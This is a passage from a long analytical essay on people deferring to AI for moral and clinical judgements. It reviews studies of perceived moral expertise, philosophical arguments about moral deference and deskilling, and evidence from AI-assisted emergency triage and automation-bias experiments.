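People may turn to AI for moral advice because they think the advice is good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder, the study involved 900 people and 50 dilemmas, and found no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed.

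In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that some of the columns in this comparison may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They instead used the older GPT-4 and 20 columns published after its release. They gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would not decide which advice people preferred. People who weren't told who had written each piece of advice preferred the AI's 57% of the time. A group of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison.

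In the main experiment, 642 people considered dilemmas under one of three conditions. Those who saw only the dilemma preferred to get advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who saw both pieces of advice, with their sources, favoured the AI's in 46.8% of cases, and those who saw both without sources favoured it in 53.7%. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* presents this as showing that attitudes change once people see how good the advice is.

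That may be so, but the question also changed. The people who saw only the dilemma chose whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI, while the others chose which of two texts was more useful. Someone could prefer a human adviser and still find the chatbot's answer more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect the wording. The gap between 46.8% and 53.7% is more reliable, because people answered the same question about the same texts, and it suggests that an AI label makes advice somewhat less appealing.

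Terwiesch told Penn Today that Appiah attributes the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* similarly credits style for the AI's advantage in an earlier comparison with university students. If Appiah is right about the average, people may rate the advice highly because it matches what they already think, in which case it would change their views little. The raters were also judging advice to a stranger. Landes and colleagues found that people's opinion of an adviser was a poor guide to its influence on them, so these ratings help explain why people might consult an AI but not how its advice affects them.

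Some people are also more inclined than others to ask AI for moral advice at all. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys, covering 695 Americans in total, in which people who prayed and attended services more often also reported seeking moral advice from chatbots more often. This may be surprising, given that Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, and somewhat lower (0.21 and 0.27) when people rated their own religiousness. The association remained after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics, but it is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation between people.

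Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations. The strongest was that religious people seek moral advice more often in general, including from 13 kinds of source that were neither religious nor AI. A belief that chatbots have moral authority explained a smaller part. Respect for authority in general explained nothing further after the researchers controlled for the other factors. The surveys were taken at a single moment, so they can't establish that religion causes any of this, and they asked about seeking advice rather than following it. But they suggest that many people who consult a chatbot on moral matters use it alongside other advisers rather than trusting it alone.

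### From a slider to conduct

In the experiments by Krügel, Landes and their colleagues, people gave their judgements within minutes of reading the advice, and their answers had no real consequences. In Landes and colleagues' third study, the average shift was also too small to reverse the average answer. Among people who read good reasons or none, the average went from 25.3 to 16.9, which is still on the altruistic side of the slider. A shift of that size could change the decision of someone near the middle, but a person with a firm view would probably still act as they had intended.

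There is much less evidence about conduct. In an experiment reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), advice promoting dishonesty made people behave more dishonestly, but advice promoting honesty did not make them more honest, whether the advice came from AI or from humans. In Landes and colleagues' second study, self-interested advice similarly moved people further than altruistic advice. That may simply be because people's first answers to such dilemmas tend to be altruistic, which leaves less room to move in that direction. If the pattern holds more widely, AI advice may be better at excusing what people are already tempted to do than at improving their behaviour.

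It is also unclear how long any change lasts. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found were short-lived, because people seemed to respond to superficial features of the advice. They point to research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But those conversations lasted several turns and concerned matters of fact. Landes and colleagues used four sentences of fixed text from a 2024 model, and they accept that a longer exchange might persuade people more.

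Repeated advice might affect people differently from advice given once. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with AI advisers, used one kind of moral trade-off and recommends following people across many dilemmas to see whether they gradually adopt an adviser's moral outlook. A triage nurse, for example, may see the same software's ranking for every patient. Small, consistent influences on the nurse's decisions could add up over a year, or the nurse could learn to ignore the rankings.

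## Is it wrong to take a moral judgement from a machine?

Philosophers were debating moral deference long before people could ask a chatbot for a moral judgement. Many of them accept that people should sometimes take a moral view on trust, but think this has drawbacks that taking a fact on trust does not. Some of these drawbacks change when the adviser is a machine.

### Taking a moral view on someone's word

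In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen argues that forming a moral belief purely on someone's word is more troubling than forming a factual belief that way, and that keeping a moral belief on that basis is usually worse than forming it. If a friend describes how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, it is normal to believe this and still have no better source for it twenty years later. But if the friend says it would be wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction, a person who still believed that after twenty years only because the friend had said so would seem to have missed something.

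The debate concerns "pure" deference, which Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, distinguishes from relying on an adviser who knows more of the facts. A nurse who accepts a triage system's estimate that a man has a 12% risk of deteriorating relies on it for a fact. Pure deference begins when the nurse also accepts, because the system ranks him first, that this risk matters more than a woman's pain. The ranking combines the estimate with the moral judgement, so a nurse can easily go from relying on the first to deferring on the second without noticing.

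Philosophers who object to moral deference are called pessimists. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills reviews several possible grounds for pessimism, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that deferring damages a person's character. Her best-known argument is that people who defer miss out on moral understanding. On her view, people who understand a moral question can explain their answer, follow other people's explanations and reach conclusions for themselves. A nurse who knows only that the man with the fever should be treated first can repeat that decision, but may not know whom to treat first when the fever is lower and the patient in pain is a child. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa finds Hills's account too narrow and argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong.

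Other pessimists worry more about character and conduct. Robert Howell thinks people can act well on someone else's advice but cannot develop virtue that way, because virtue takes practice, according to Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) in *Rage against the authority machines*. Sarah McGrath and Hills both argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, according to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. McGrath also sees a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts, since people happily defer about other kinds of facts. Mogensen suggests that moral judgements taken from others are inauthentic.

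Optimists reply that deference can lead people to act better. David Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, describes sharing the national fervour whenever fighting breaks out and regretting it weeks later. His colleague Alon tends to start with the view that Enoch eventually reaches. Enoch concludes that if he has to vote before he has time to reflect, he should adopt Alon's view. If he relied on his own judgement, he would run a greater risk of supporting an unjust war just so that the opinion could be his own.

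Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* goes further and denies that anything is wrong with moral deference. But even someone who values moral understanding can accept Enoch's conclusion. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but points out that ignoring it would not necessarily help them understand more. A nurse who follows good advice can still think about it later.

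### Why the unease remains

Fileva accepts exceptions like Enoch's but still thinks there is a presumption against moral deference. Fileva argues that the usual explanations of this presumption fail because they would also count against trusting one's own intuitions. Many people feel sure that it is right to divert the trolley and wrong to push the stranger, but cannot explain the difference. They lack understanding, yet few philosophers tell them to ignore the feeling. A perfectly wise person would do better, but falling short of perfect wisdom is not usually improper. Deference also leaves people some autonomy, since they can still choose whom to trust.

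Fileva's own explanation is based on a person's role in their community. Modern Western societies expect every capable adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics, but they leave physics to physicists. Someone who always defers on moral questions takes no part in this "collective moral governance" and cannot warn others when an accepted view seems wrong.

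This explains the unease well, but it doesn't yet show that the unease is justified. Fileva notes that some religious and traditional societies approve of moral deference. She defends the unease by arguing that a community has a better chance of finding the moral truth if it consults everyone, because any single authority may be selfish or mistaken. That is a good reason for a whole society not to defer, but a weaker one for any particular person. One nurse who follows the software hardly reduces the range of moral opinion in a country, though the loss would be serious if every nurse followed the same software.

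Knutzen bases the presumption on an ideal of moral agency. He doubts that moral understanding can support it, because understanding is hard to achieve. If it were the only thing at stake, people with little prospect of understanding a question, perhaps because they had less education, would have little reason to think about it for themselves. He appeals instead to four goods that are within most people's reach:

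- People can justify their conduct to others with reasons that are really their own. Someone who gave up meat only because Sam recommended it can find arguments when a friend asks, but those arguments are not why they did it.
- Independent thinkers help to correct bad moral norms. In a highly deferential population, a mistaken belief can spread like an infection.
- People see the point of the rules they live under, which matters more in morality than in a game because nobody can opt out and the penalties can be severe.
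- They remain able to reason about new cases.

Deferring once does little harm to any of these. Knutzen thinks people should defer in urgent, high-stakes cases, such as whether to withdraw life support from a person in a coma, if they have reason to think someone else is better placed to judge. He objects mainly to deference that continues when there is time to think. By this standard, a nurse with a full waiting room may follow the ranking tonight, but should not follow it for ten years without asking why risk comes before pain.

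### Designing a moral adviser

Philosophers have proposed machines designed to give moral advice. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from the premise that people fall short of their own standards when they lack information, apply their principles inconsistently or give in to temptation. A shopper may care about hens but have no time to find out which eggs are genuinely free range. An artificial moral advisor would ask the shopper about their values, gather the facts and recommend the eggs that fit those values best.

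Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser draws on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The adviser would share those last three traits but take its values from the user. Its advice would therefore take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

That removes much of the worry about deference. A shopper who has already decided that animal welfare matters, and asks only which eggs meet that standard, relies on the machine for facts. The worry returns when principles conflict. Someone who cares about hens, farm workers and the price has to weigh them against each other, and an adviser that infers the weights from the user's earlier answers may do the weighing for them. Knutzen cites Eric Wiland's distinction between deferring about which reasons matter and about how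 much each one matters. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser leaves the first question to the user but may answer the second.

The proposal also suits private choices better than public ones. A nurse's personal values should not determine who waits in an emergency department, so an adviser there would have to apply values the hospital had adopted. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) uses kidney allocation as the test case for a method of building human morality into AI. Meier describes a working adviser for clinical ethics whose recommendations, in preliminary results, were close to those of human ethicists. This agreement is some evidence of competence, but it cannot show that the system is better than the ethicists.

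O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, warn that AI ethics assistants may prompt users to adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. As a remedy, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai propose an "inspiration machine", which helps users see the moral point for themselves, for example by asking questions or exposing a contradiction. They contrast it with an "authority machine", which tells users what to do. They compare the authority machine to telling someone that it is raining, which leaves the person relying on the speaker, and the inspiration machine to pointing out of the window so that the person can see the rain.

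An advantage of using a machine for inspiration is that it need not be reliable. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine a biologist whose colleague jokes, whenever she writes a paper, that she has messed up the statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot that understood nothing could prompt a sound moral thought in the same way. They also argue that if the machine stopped working, a person who had only followed its instructions would be no better at moral reasoning than before, even if those instructions had come from values they entered themselves.

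How well this would work is uncertain. In the experiments described earlier, people often followed advice that came without reasons, so a well-designed question may not be enough to make them think. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that moral reflection is tiring and that most people want assistants to make life easier. A nurse who has to decide in seconds would not want to discuss first principles. The approach seems better suited to training, or to the meeting where a hospital sets its threshold.

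### Who bears the weight of the decision?

A machine that gave only correct answers would still, on one view, be the wrong thing to decide certain questions. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, has in mind decisions about life and liberty made by people who already have duties to those affected, as doctors have to patients and judges to defendants. The argument runs roughly as follows:

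1. Some decisions affect a person's most basic interests, especially life and liberty, and fall to someone who already owes that person care or justice.
2. The person affected is entitled to recognition respect, the respect that everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
3. In such cases, this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight". They must endorse the decision for this particular person, understand what it means for that person's life, and take responsibility for it even when it is correct.
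4. Only a moral agent can do this. An AI system cannot, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
5. A person who merely reports the system's output has not endorsed it, and so does not bear the weight either.
6. When people outsource such a decision, therefore, nobody bears the weight, and the person affected is denied the respect they deserve. This is true even if human experts would have decided the same way.
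7. There is therefore a right to a human decision in at least some of these cases. Public deliberation should settle which.

A woman with a severe infection might have a 90% chance of survival if her doctor chooses the treatment and 95% if a machine does. She could reasonably care more about the extra five percentage points than about having a human decide. Susienka concedes that outsourcing may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who want a machine to decide should perhaps be able to have one. So the loss described in the argument is real, but it can be outweighed, and the patient seems free to accept it. Triage complicates this because one ranking covers everyone in the room, and some of them may be unconscious and unable to consent.

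Often the woman would not have to choose, because her doctor could study the machine's recommendation, consider what it means for her and adopt it. That would satisfy step 3 and give her the better treatment. Susienka calls this kind of human review a reasonable compromise at first sight, but doubts that reviewers would often override the system, because they are under pressure to conform. However, even a doctor who thinks carefully will rarely override a very good system, so few overrides would not show that nobody was bearing the weight of the decision. The argument is strongest when the doctor cannot understand the recommendation or has no time to consider it, and so cannot endorse it.

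Step 5 also counts against a doctor who applies a written protocol without thinking. Doctors have always relied on what happened to similar patients, so Susienka goes too far in also complaining that we can learn nothing about an individual case from statistics. The woman would be right to treat the 95% as a reason to choose the machine's treatment.

Susienka also thinks outsourcing harms the person who does it. A judge who has to sentence a defendant may begin to doubt the law that requires the sentence, but is less likely to when reporting a sentence chosen by a machine. If this became normal, citizens might stop thinking of the rules as theirs to change. John Danaher, by contrast, has defended letting machines make some tragic choices for people.

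### When the machine is reliably better

If a machine is right more often than its user, it may seem irrational for the user to do anything except follow it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls a version of this view "AI preemptionism", the idea that the system's answer should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that when one source has a consistently more accurate track record than another, mixing the two risks making the result worse.

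Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because a superior system can still miss something the user knows, and partly because AI systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might reveal a human expert's mistake. He recommends deferring by default except when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has information the system probably did not consider, as when a nurse notices that the second patient's lips are turning blue.

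All this concerns questions of fact, and a track record is harder to establish in morality. A hospital can check how many high-risk patients later deteriorated, but no later event will show whether their risk deserved priority over someone else's pain. Enoch had a partial substitute, because on reflection he kept coming round to Alon's view. That test is less reliable with an AI adviser if its advice also influences the reflection. A hospital could therefore establish that a triage system predicts better than nurses do without establishing that it weighs patients' interests better.

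Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, sees a danger in deferring to machines even when their advice really is better. In the abstract of his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, carried in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he accepts that following such advice is often rational. Over a career, though, many rational acts of deference may wear away the abilities on which meaningful human control depends. Institutions make this more likely when they demand an explanation only from people who depart from the recommendation. Kant blamed immaturity of judgement on a lack of courage, but Smith thinks this explanation does not fit people who made a sound decision each time, so urging them to think for themselves will not help.

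Deferring to software could erode a person's own skill, which would strengthen the case for deferring. Suppose software makes the right triage decision 92% of the time and a nurse does so 85% of the time. Following the software improves accuracy by seven percentage points. If the nurse's own accuracy falls to 70% after years of following it, the gain rises to 22 points.

The same figures raise a difficulty for Smith. If the software is unavailable for 2% of decisions, the nurse's decline reduces overall accuracy only from about 91.9% to 91.6%. That is well above the 85% the nurse once achieved alone, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy might accept the decline. It would have more reason to worry if a skilled nurse could spot some of the software's mistakes. A nurse who caught half of them, without rejecting any correct recommendations, would raise accuracy to 96%, and the hospital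 would lose those four points if the nurse lost that skill.

Smith's case for preserving human judgement rests on accountability as well as accuracy. People managing their own affairs can decide how much taking part matters to them. An official who decides for others has less freedom, because those people are entitled to a decision from an office that can answer for it. In court, that entitlement belongs to the litigant, not the judge, so the judge must adopt the machine's analysis rather than merely sign it. This requirement is similar to Susienka's fifth step but less demanding. A hospital might satisfy Smith by naming a clinician who has examined the recommendation and can answer for it, whereas Susienka would also want that clinician to feel the weight of the decision.

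Smith also warns that by the time an official exercises judgement, the system that prepared the file may already have determined which questions come up. A review of outcomes would not detect this. If triage software never displays pain scores, a nurse could sincerely agree with every ranking without ever considering whether pain should count.

### Do people lose moral skill?

Smith's prediction assumes that judgement fades without use. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of moral ability through reliance on technology "moral deskilling". As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai present her account, moral skill needs repeated practice in suitable conditions. New skills can make up for the loss of some old ones, but not for the loss of the ability to judge justly and compassionately.

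In *AI and Phronesis*, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise a similar worry about practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought develops through habitual practice. Their worry covers routine judgements as well as obvious moral dilemmas, so it is especially relevant to triage, where a nurse may make dozens of small decisions in a shift without thinking of any of them as moral.

The evidence for moral deskilling is thin. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support the general idea with research that linked habitual use of GPS to poorer spatial memory. That makes deskilling plausible, but people practise moral judgement in more settings than they practise navigation. A nurse who follows software all day still has to decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. People can also learn from machines. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite a study in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs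 played. But a nurse who only has to press "accept" has much less reason to work out why a recommendation is good than those players had to understand the machine's moves.

The claim still needs a direct test. Researchers could follow new nurses for several years, some working with ranked lists and others without, and regularly ask both groups to judge and explain unfamiliar cases unaided. Until then, moral deskilling is a reasonable concern about heavy, unreflective use, but there is little evidence of how fast it happens or whether it can be reversed.

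### Which objections would better advice remove?

If a wise colleague gave the nurse exactly the same advice as the software, any objection that still applied would be to deference in general. The table shows how well the main objections hold up in that case, and in one where the software's advice is much better.

| Objection | Does it apply to a human adviser? | Would better AI advice remove it? |
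|---|---|---|
| The user has no reasons of their own | Yes | No, unless the user comes to see the reasons and so stops deferring |
| The user gets out of practice | Yes, if they defer often | No, and it could make the problem worse |
| Many people make the same mistake | Yes, but usually fewer people | Partly: mistakes would be rarer but still shared |
| The advice is biased or inconsistent | Sometimes | Yes, if those faults were corrected |
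| The adviser cannot take responsibility | No | No |

Only the last objection is specific to AI, and it depends on what kind of thing the adviser is. It is a reason not to let the machine decide, but it applies much less to a clinician who considers the machine's advice and then takes responsibility for following it. Deferring to AI also lacks some of the benefits of deferring to people. Knutzen mentions optimists who value deference because it builds trust in close relationships or gives a fair hearing to people whose word others have unjustly discounted, but deferring to software does neither.

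Taking a single moral judgement from a machine is not wrong in itself, and it may be right when time is short and there is good reason to think the advice is sound. Making a habit of it is harder to defend, especially for someone who decides for other people. But the better the advice, the more is lost by avoiding the habit. If a machine would save five more patients in every hundred, a hospital that chose not to use it, in order to keep its doctors practised in making such decisions, would have to justify those five deaths.

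## What happens when clinicians triage with AI advice?

In the largest study of real emergency care, nurses who triaged with AI advice sorted patients somewhat better and moved them through the department faster. In experiments, though, wrong advice led many clinicians to make mistakes they would probably have avoided alone. Both findings concern medical facts, such as who will need intensive care. Researchers have rarely tested how AI advice affects clinicians' judgement about who ought to come first.

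### From the front desk to the queue

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool that three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States adopted between 2021 and 2023. The man with the fever and the woman with the broken wrist would pass through it as follows:

1. The nurse enters each patient's age, sex, way of arriving, main complaint and vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature and blood pressure). The tool also uses the patient's active medical problems.
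2. The tool estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or go to intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them.
3. It turns these into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A high enough risk of critical illness or emergency surgery leads to level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether the patient gets a 3, 4 or 5.
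4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the level and a short explanation of what raised or lowered it.
5. The nurse accepts the level or assigns a different one.
6. Patients at levels 1 and 2 have priority for immediate evaluation. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff can treat them quickly and they may not need a bed. Patients at level 3 take the ordinary route and typically wait longer.

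The man might get a 2 and the woman a 4. The listed inputs don't include pain scores, so the nurse sees no figure for how much she is suffering, although her main complaint may mention pain. Despite her lower priority, she may go home in a cast long before a level 3 patient with an unexplained stomach ache gets a bed. The level also affects what kind of room patients get and whether a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant sees them, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

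The explanation in step 4 comes from a separate calculation that divides the score among the inputs. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns that such explanations can change when the input changes slightly. They may also raise trust without helping clinicians tell good advice from bad. At best, the nurse learns from the explanation that a fast pulse raised the man's risk, but not why that risk should come before the woman's pain.

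### Three departments, before and after

Taylor and colleagues (2025) evaluated this tool in the journal NEJM AI. They compared the 180 days before each department adopted it with the 180 days after, across 174,648 visits. After adoption, nurses used the middle of the scale less. The share of patients at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, while the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The share at levels 1 and 2 fell slightly, from about 27% to 25%.

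Nurses also became better at spotting patients who would later die in hospital or need intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study. They did this while placing fewer patients in the top two triage levels, so the improvement can't be explained by nurses simply marking more people as urgent.

The median stay also fell, from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space. The largest improvement was for the sickest patients, who reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

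A before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes, such as seasonal changes in who comes to hospital. The researchers were also testing a program they had created, and three of them are now affiliated with Danaher, a diagnostics company. They did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study can't show whether faster care saved lives. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, which gives hospitals another reason to like the tool. Levin and colleagues estimate that profit rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same.

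Triage can improve on average while getting worse for some patients. AHRQ notes that in earlier research at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, Black patients had 20% greater odds of mis-triage than White patients, and there were also gaps by income and gender. Software could narrow such gaps by treating the same symptoms in the same way, but it could also preserve them. The tool in Taylor and colleagues' study does not use race, but it does use age, sex and known medical problems, and someone who has seldom seen a doctor will have fewer problems on record.

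The tool also changed which patients counted as urgent. Nurses placed more older people in the top levels and more younger people in the lowest ones. Chest pain became more common among low-urgency patients, and shortness of breath among high-urgency ones. If the tool's predictions are right, triage became more accurate, but that alone doesn't show that it became fairer to someone like a frightened 25-year-old with chest pain.

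### Agreement and deference

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who often agreed generally outperformed the AI alone, while those who rarely agreed always did worse than it. The researchers point out that the first group may have been better nurses, who knew when the tool was right. The result therefore doesn't show that nurses should agree with the tool more.

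Agreement is a poor measure of deference in any case. Suppose a nurse would choose the same level as the tool for a proportion *a* of patients without seeing its advice, and gives way in a proportion *d* of the remaining cases. The agreement rate is then:

agreement = a + (1 − a) × d

Two nurses could each agree with an AI triage tool for 85% of patients, even though it influences one much more than the other. The first would have chosen the tool's triage level for 80% of patients without its advice, and switches to it for another 5%. The second would have chosen it for only 60%, and switches for another 25%. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know which level each nurse had in mind before seeing the recommendation.

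Still, the high-agreement group can't have copied every recommendation, because those nurses would then have been exactly as accurate as the AI. They were more accurate, so their overrides must have helped on balance.

Nover and colleagues (2025) asked nurses at several hospitals to predict during triage which patients would be admitted. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine learning model 85.4%. Combining the two was no better than using the model alone. A nurse who gives an opinion on every patient adds a good deal of noise, but one who overrides the tool only when something looks wrong may add mostly useful information.

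### A trial in Istanbul and a language model in Hong Kong

Random allocation would deal with seasonal changes. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports randomly assigning 18,000 adults at a busy public hospital in Istanbul to one of three triage systems, with 6,000 in each group. Nurses assessed patients with Infermedica, an AI system that asks about symptoms and recommends a category; the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in the United States; or the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts used in Europe.

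| Triage system | Average wait for a doctor | Complications | Patients classed as "poor" risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infermedica | 15 minutes | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| Emergency Severity Index | 25 minutes | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Manchester | 35 minutes | 10.3% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and 39% lower than with the Emergency Severity Index. These would be very large benefits for a change in triage method, and there are good reasons to doubt them.

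The last column is the most worrying. Boğa classed patients as good, moderate or poor risk by their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, using the same definitions for all three systems. Random allocation should have put similar numbers of poor-risk patients in each group, yet the Manchester group had twice as many. The comparison of deaths is therefore unreliable, because either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with or the classification depended on which system the nurse had used.

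The triage error figures are based on less data than they appear to be. The paper lists 57 errors out of 6,000 for Infermedica and 162 for Manchester, but reviewers had read only 300 charts from each group. At the reported rates, they would have found errors in about three Infermedica charts and eight Manchester charts, a difference that chance could easily produce. The satisfaction scores also split oddly neatly at 8 out of 10, with no Infermedica score below it and no Manchester score above it.

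Boğa acknowledges several limits, including no correction for testing many outcomes at once, and calls the design observational despite the random allocation. The study excluded patients with unstable vital signs, for whom a wrong triage level would be most dangerous. It also does not report how often nurses followed the software, so it cannot show whether they deferred to it.

Researchers are also applying large language models to triage. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a system that looks up the relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases before it recommends a triage level. Wong and Wong tested it on 236 old cases from one hospital. For each case, experienced triage nurses who had not seen the original decision agreed on the correct level.

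The system matched those nurses in 80% of cases, against 54% for the same language model without the guidelines and past cases. The extra material mainly reduced overestimates of urgency, from 29% of patients to 13%. Both versions underestimated urgency for fewer than 2%. Of the 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the system had flagged 124 and the nurses on duty had flagged 117.

Wong and Wong then combined the mistakes into a weighted harm index, on which the system scored 13.7 per 100 patients and the duty nurses 19.5. Anyone who builds a weighted index must decide how bad each kind of mistake is, so this comparison contains a value judgement about the relative harm of false alarms and missed illness, much as a threshold does.

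Nobody acted on the AI's advice in Hong Kong, or in research at Beth Israel in Boston, where an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians at diagnosing emergency patients from their records, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). These results show how good the advice can be, but not what clinicians will do with it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, though GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the gap between its score and its users' suggests that they ignored or misused much of its good advice.

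A model that performs well on average can also make individual recommendations for strange reasons. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that certain words in a patient's notes changed how urgent a language model rated the case, whether the notes used those words positively or negatively. A nurse seeing one patient at a time would find that hard to notice.

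### When the advice is wrong

In the most often cited experiment on this subject, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard scale. The radiologists believed they were seeing an AI system's suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

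| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both accuracy figures in the first row, 79.7% and 19.8%, come from radiologists who were using the AI's suggestions, so the gap between them does not measure how much AI reduced accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared this with unaided reading, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. Confidence may also have mattered, since the inexperienced group gave the AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and themselves two for skill.

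Other experiments did include an unaided comparison and also found harm. Sánchez describes one in which ten readers from the UK's breast screening service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice likewise pushed accuracy below its starting level.

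Incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, Sánchez reports. Krügel and colleagues found something similar for moral advice in their experiments. A hospital that replaced its software with a confident consultant might still have the same problem.

Two more recent trials used language models. In the first, 44 physicians considered six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three patients. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and those who received flawed advice reasoned significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

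*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a possible remedy. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

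This is encouraging, but the traffic light is itself AI advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have reconsidered the patient's case, or may just have deferred to three models instead of one. The trial measured the quality of the answers, which could improve either way.

Researchers planted the errors in both trials, so the results do not show how often a current model gives bad advice. Whether AI helps overall depends partly on that rate. Suppose a nurse chooses the right level 80% of the time unaided, 95% of the time when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong. The tool then improves the nurse's accuracy only if it is right in more than about 73% of cases.

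In some settings, the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Elsewhere, a tool can be much worse than its users realise. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before anyone had tested it independently. Independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

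Prolonged use of AI may also affect how clinicians perform without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this drop as only an early signal, because the study covered just three months before and three months after the introduction, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study is also weak evidence about moral deskilling, because it tested the skill of spotting growths on a screen.

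### Following advice one doubts

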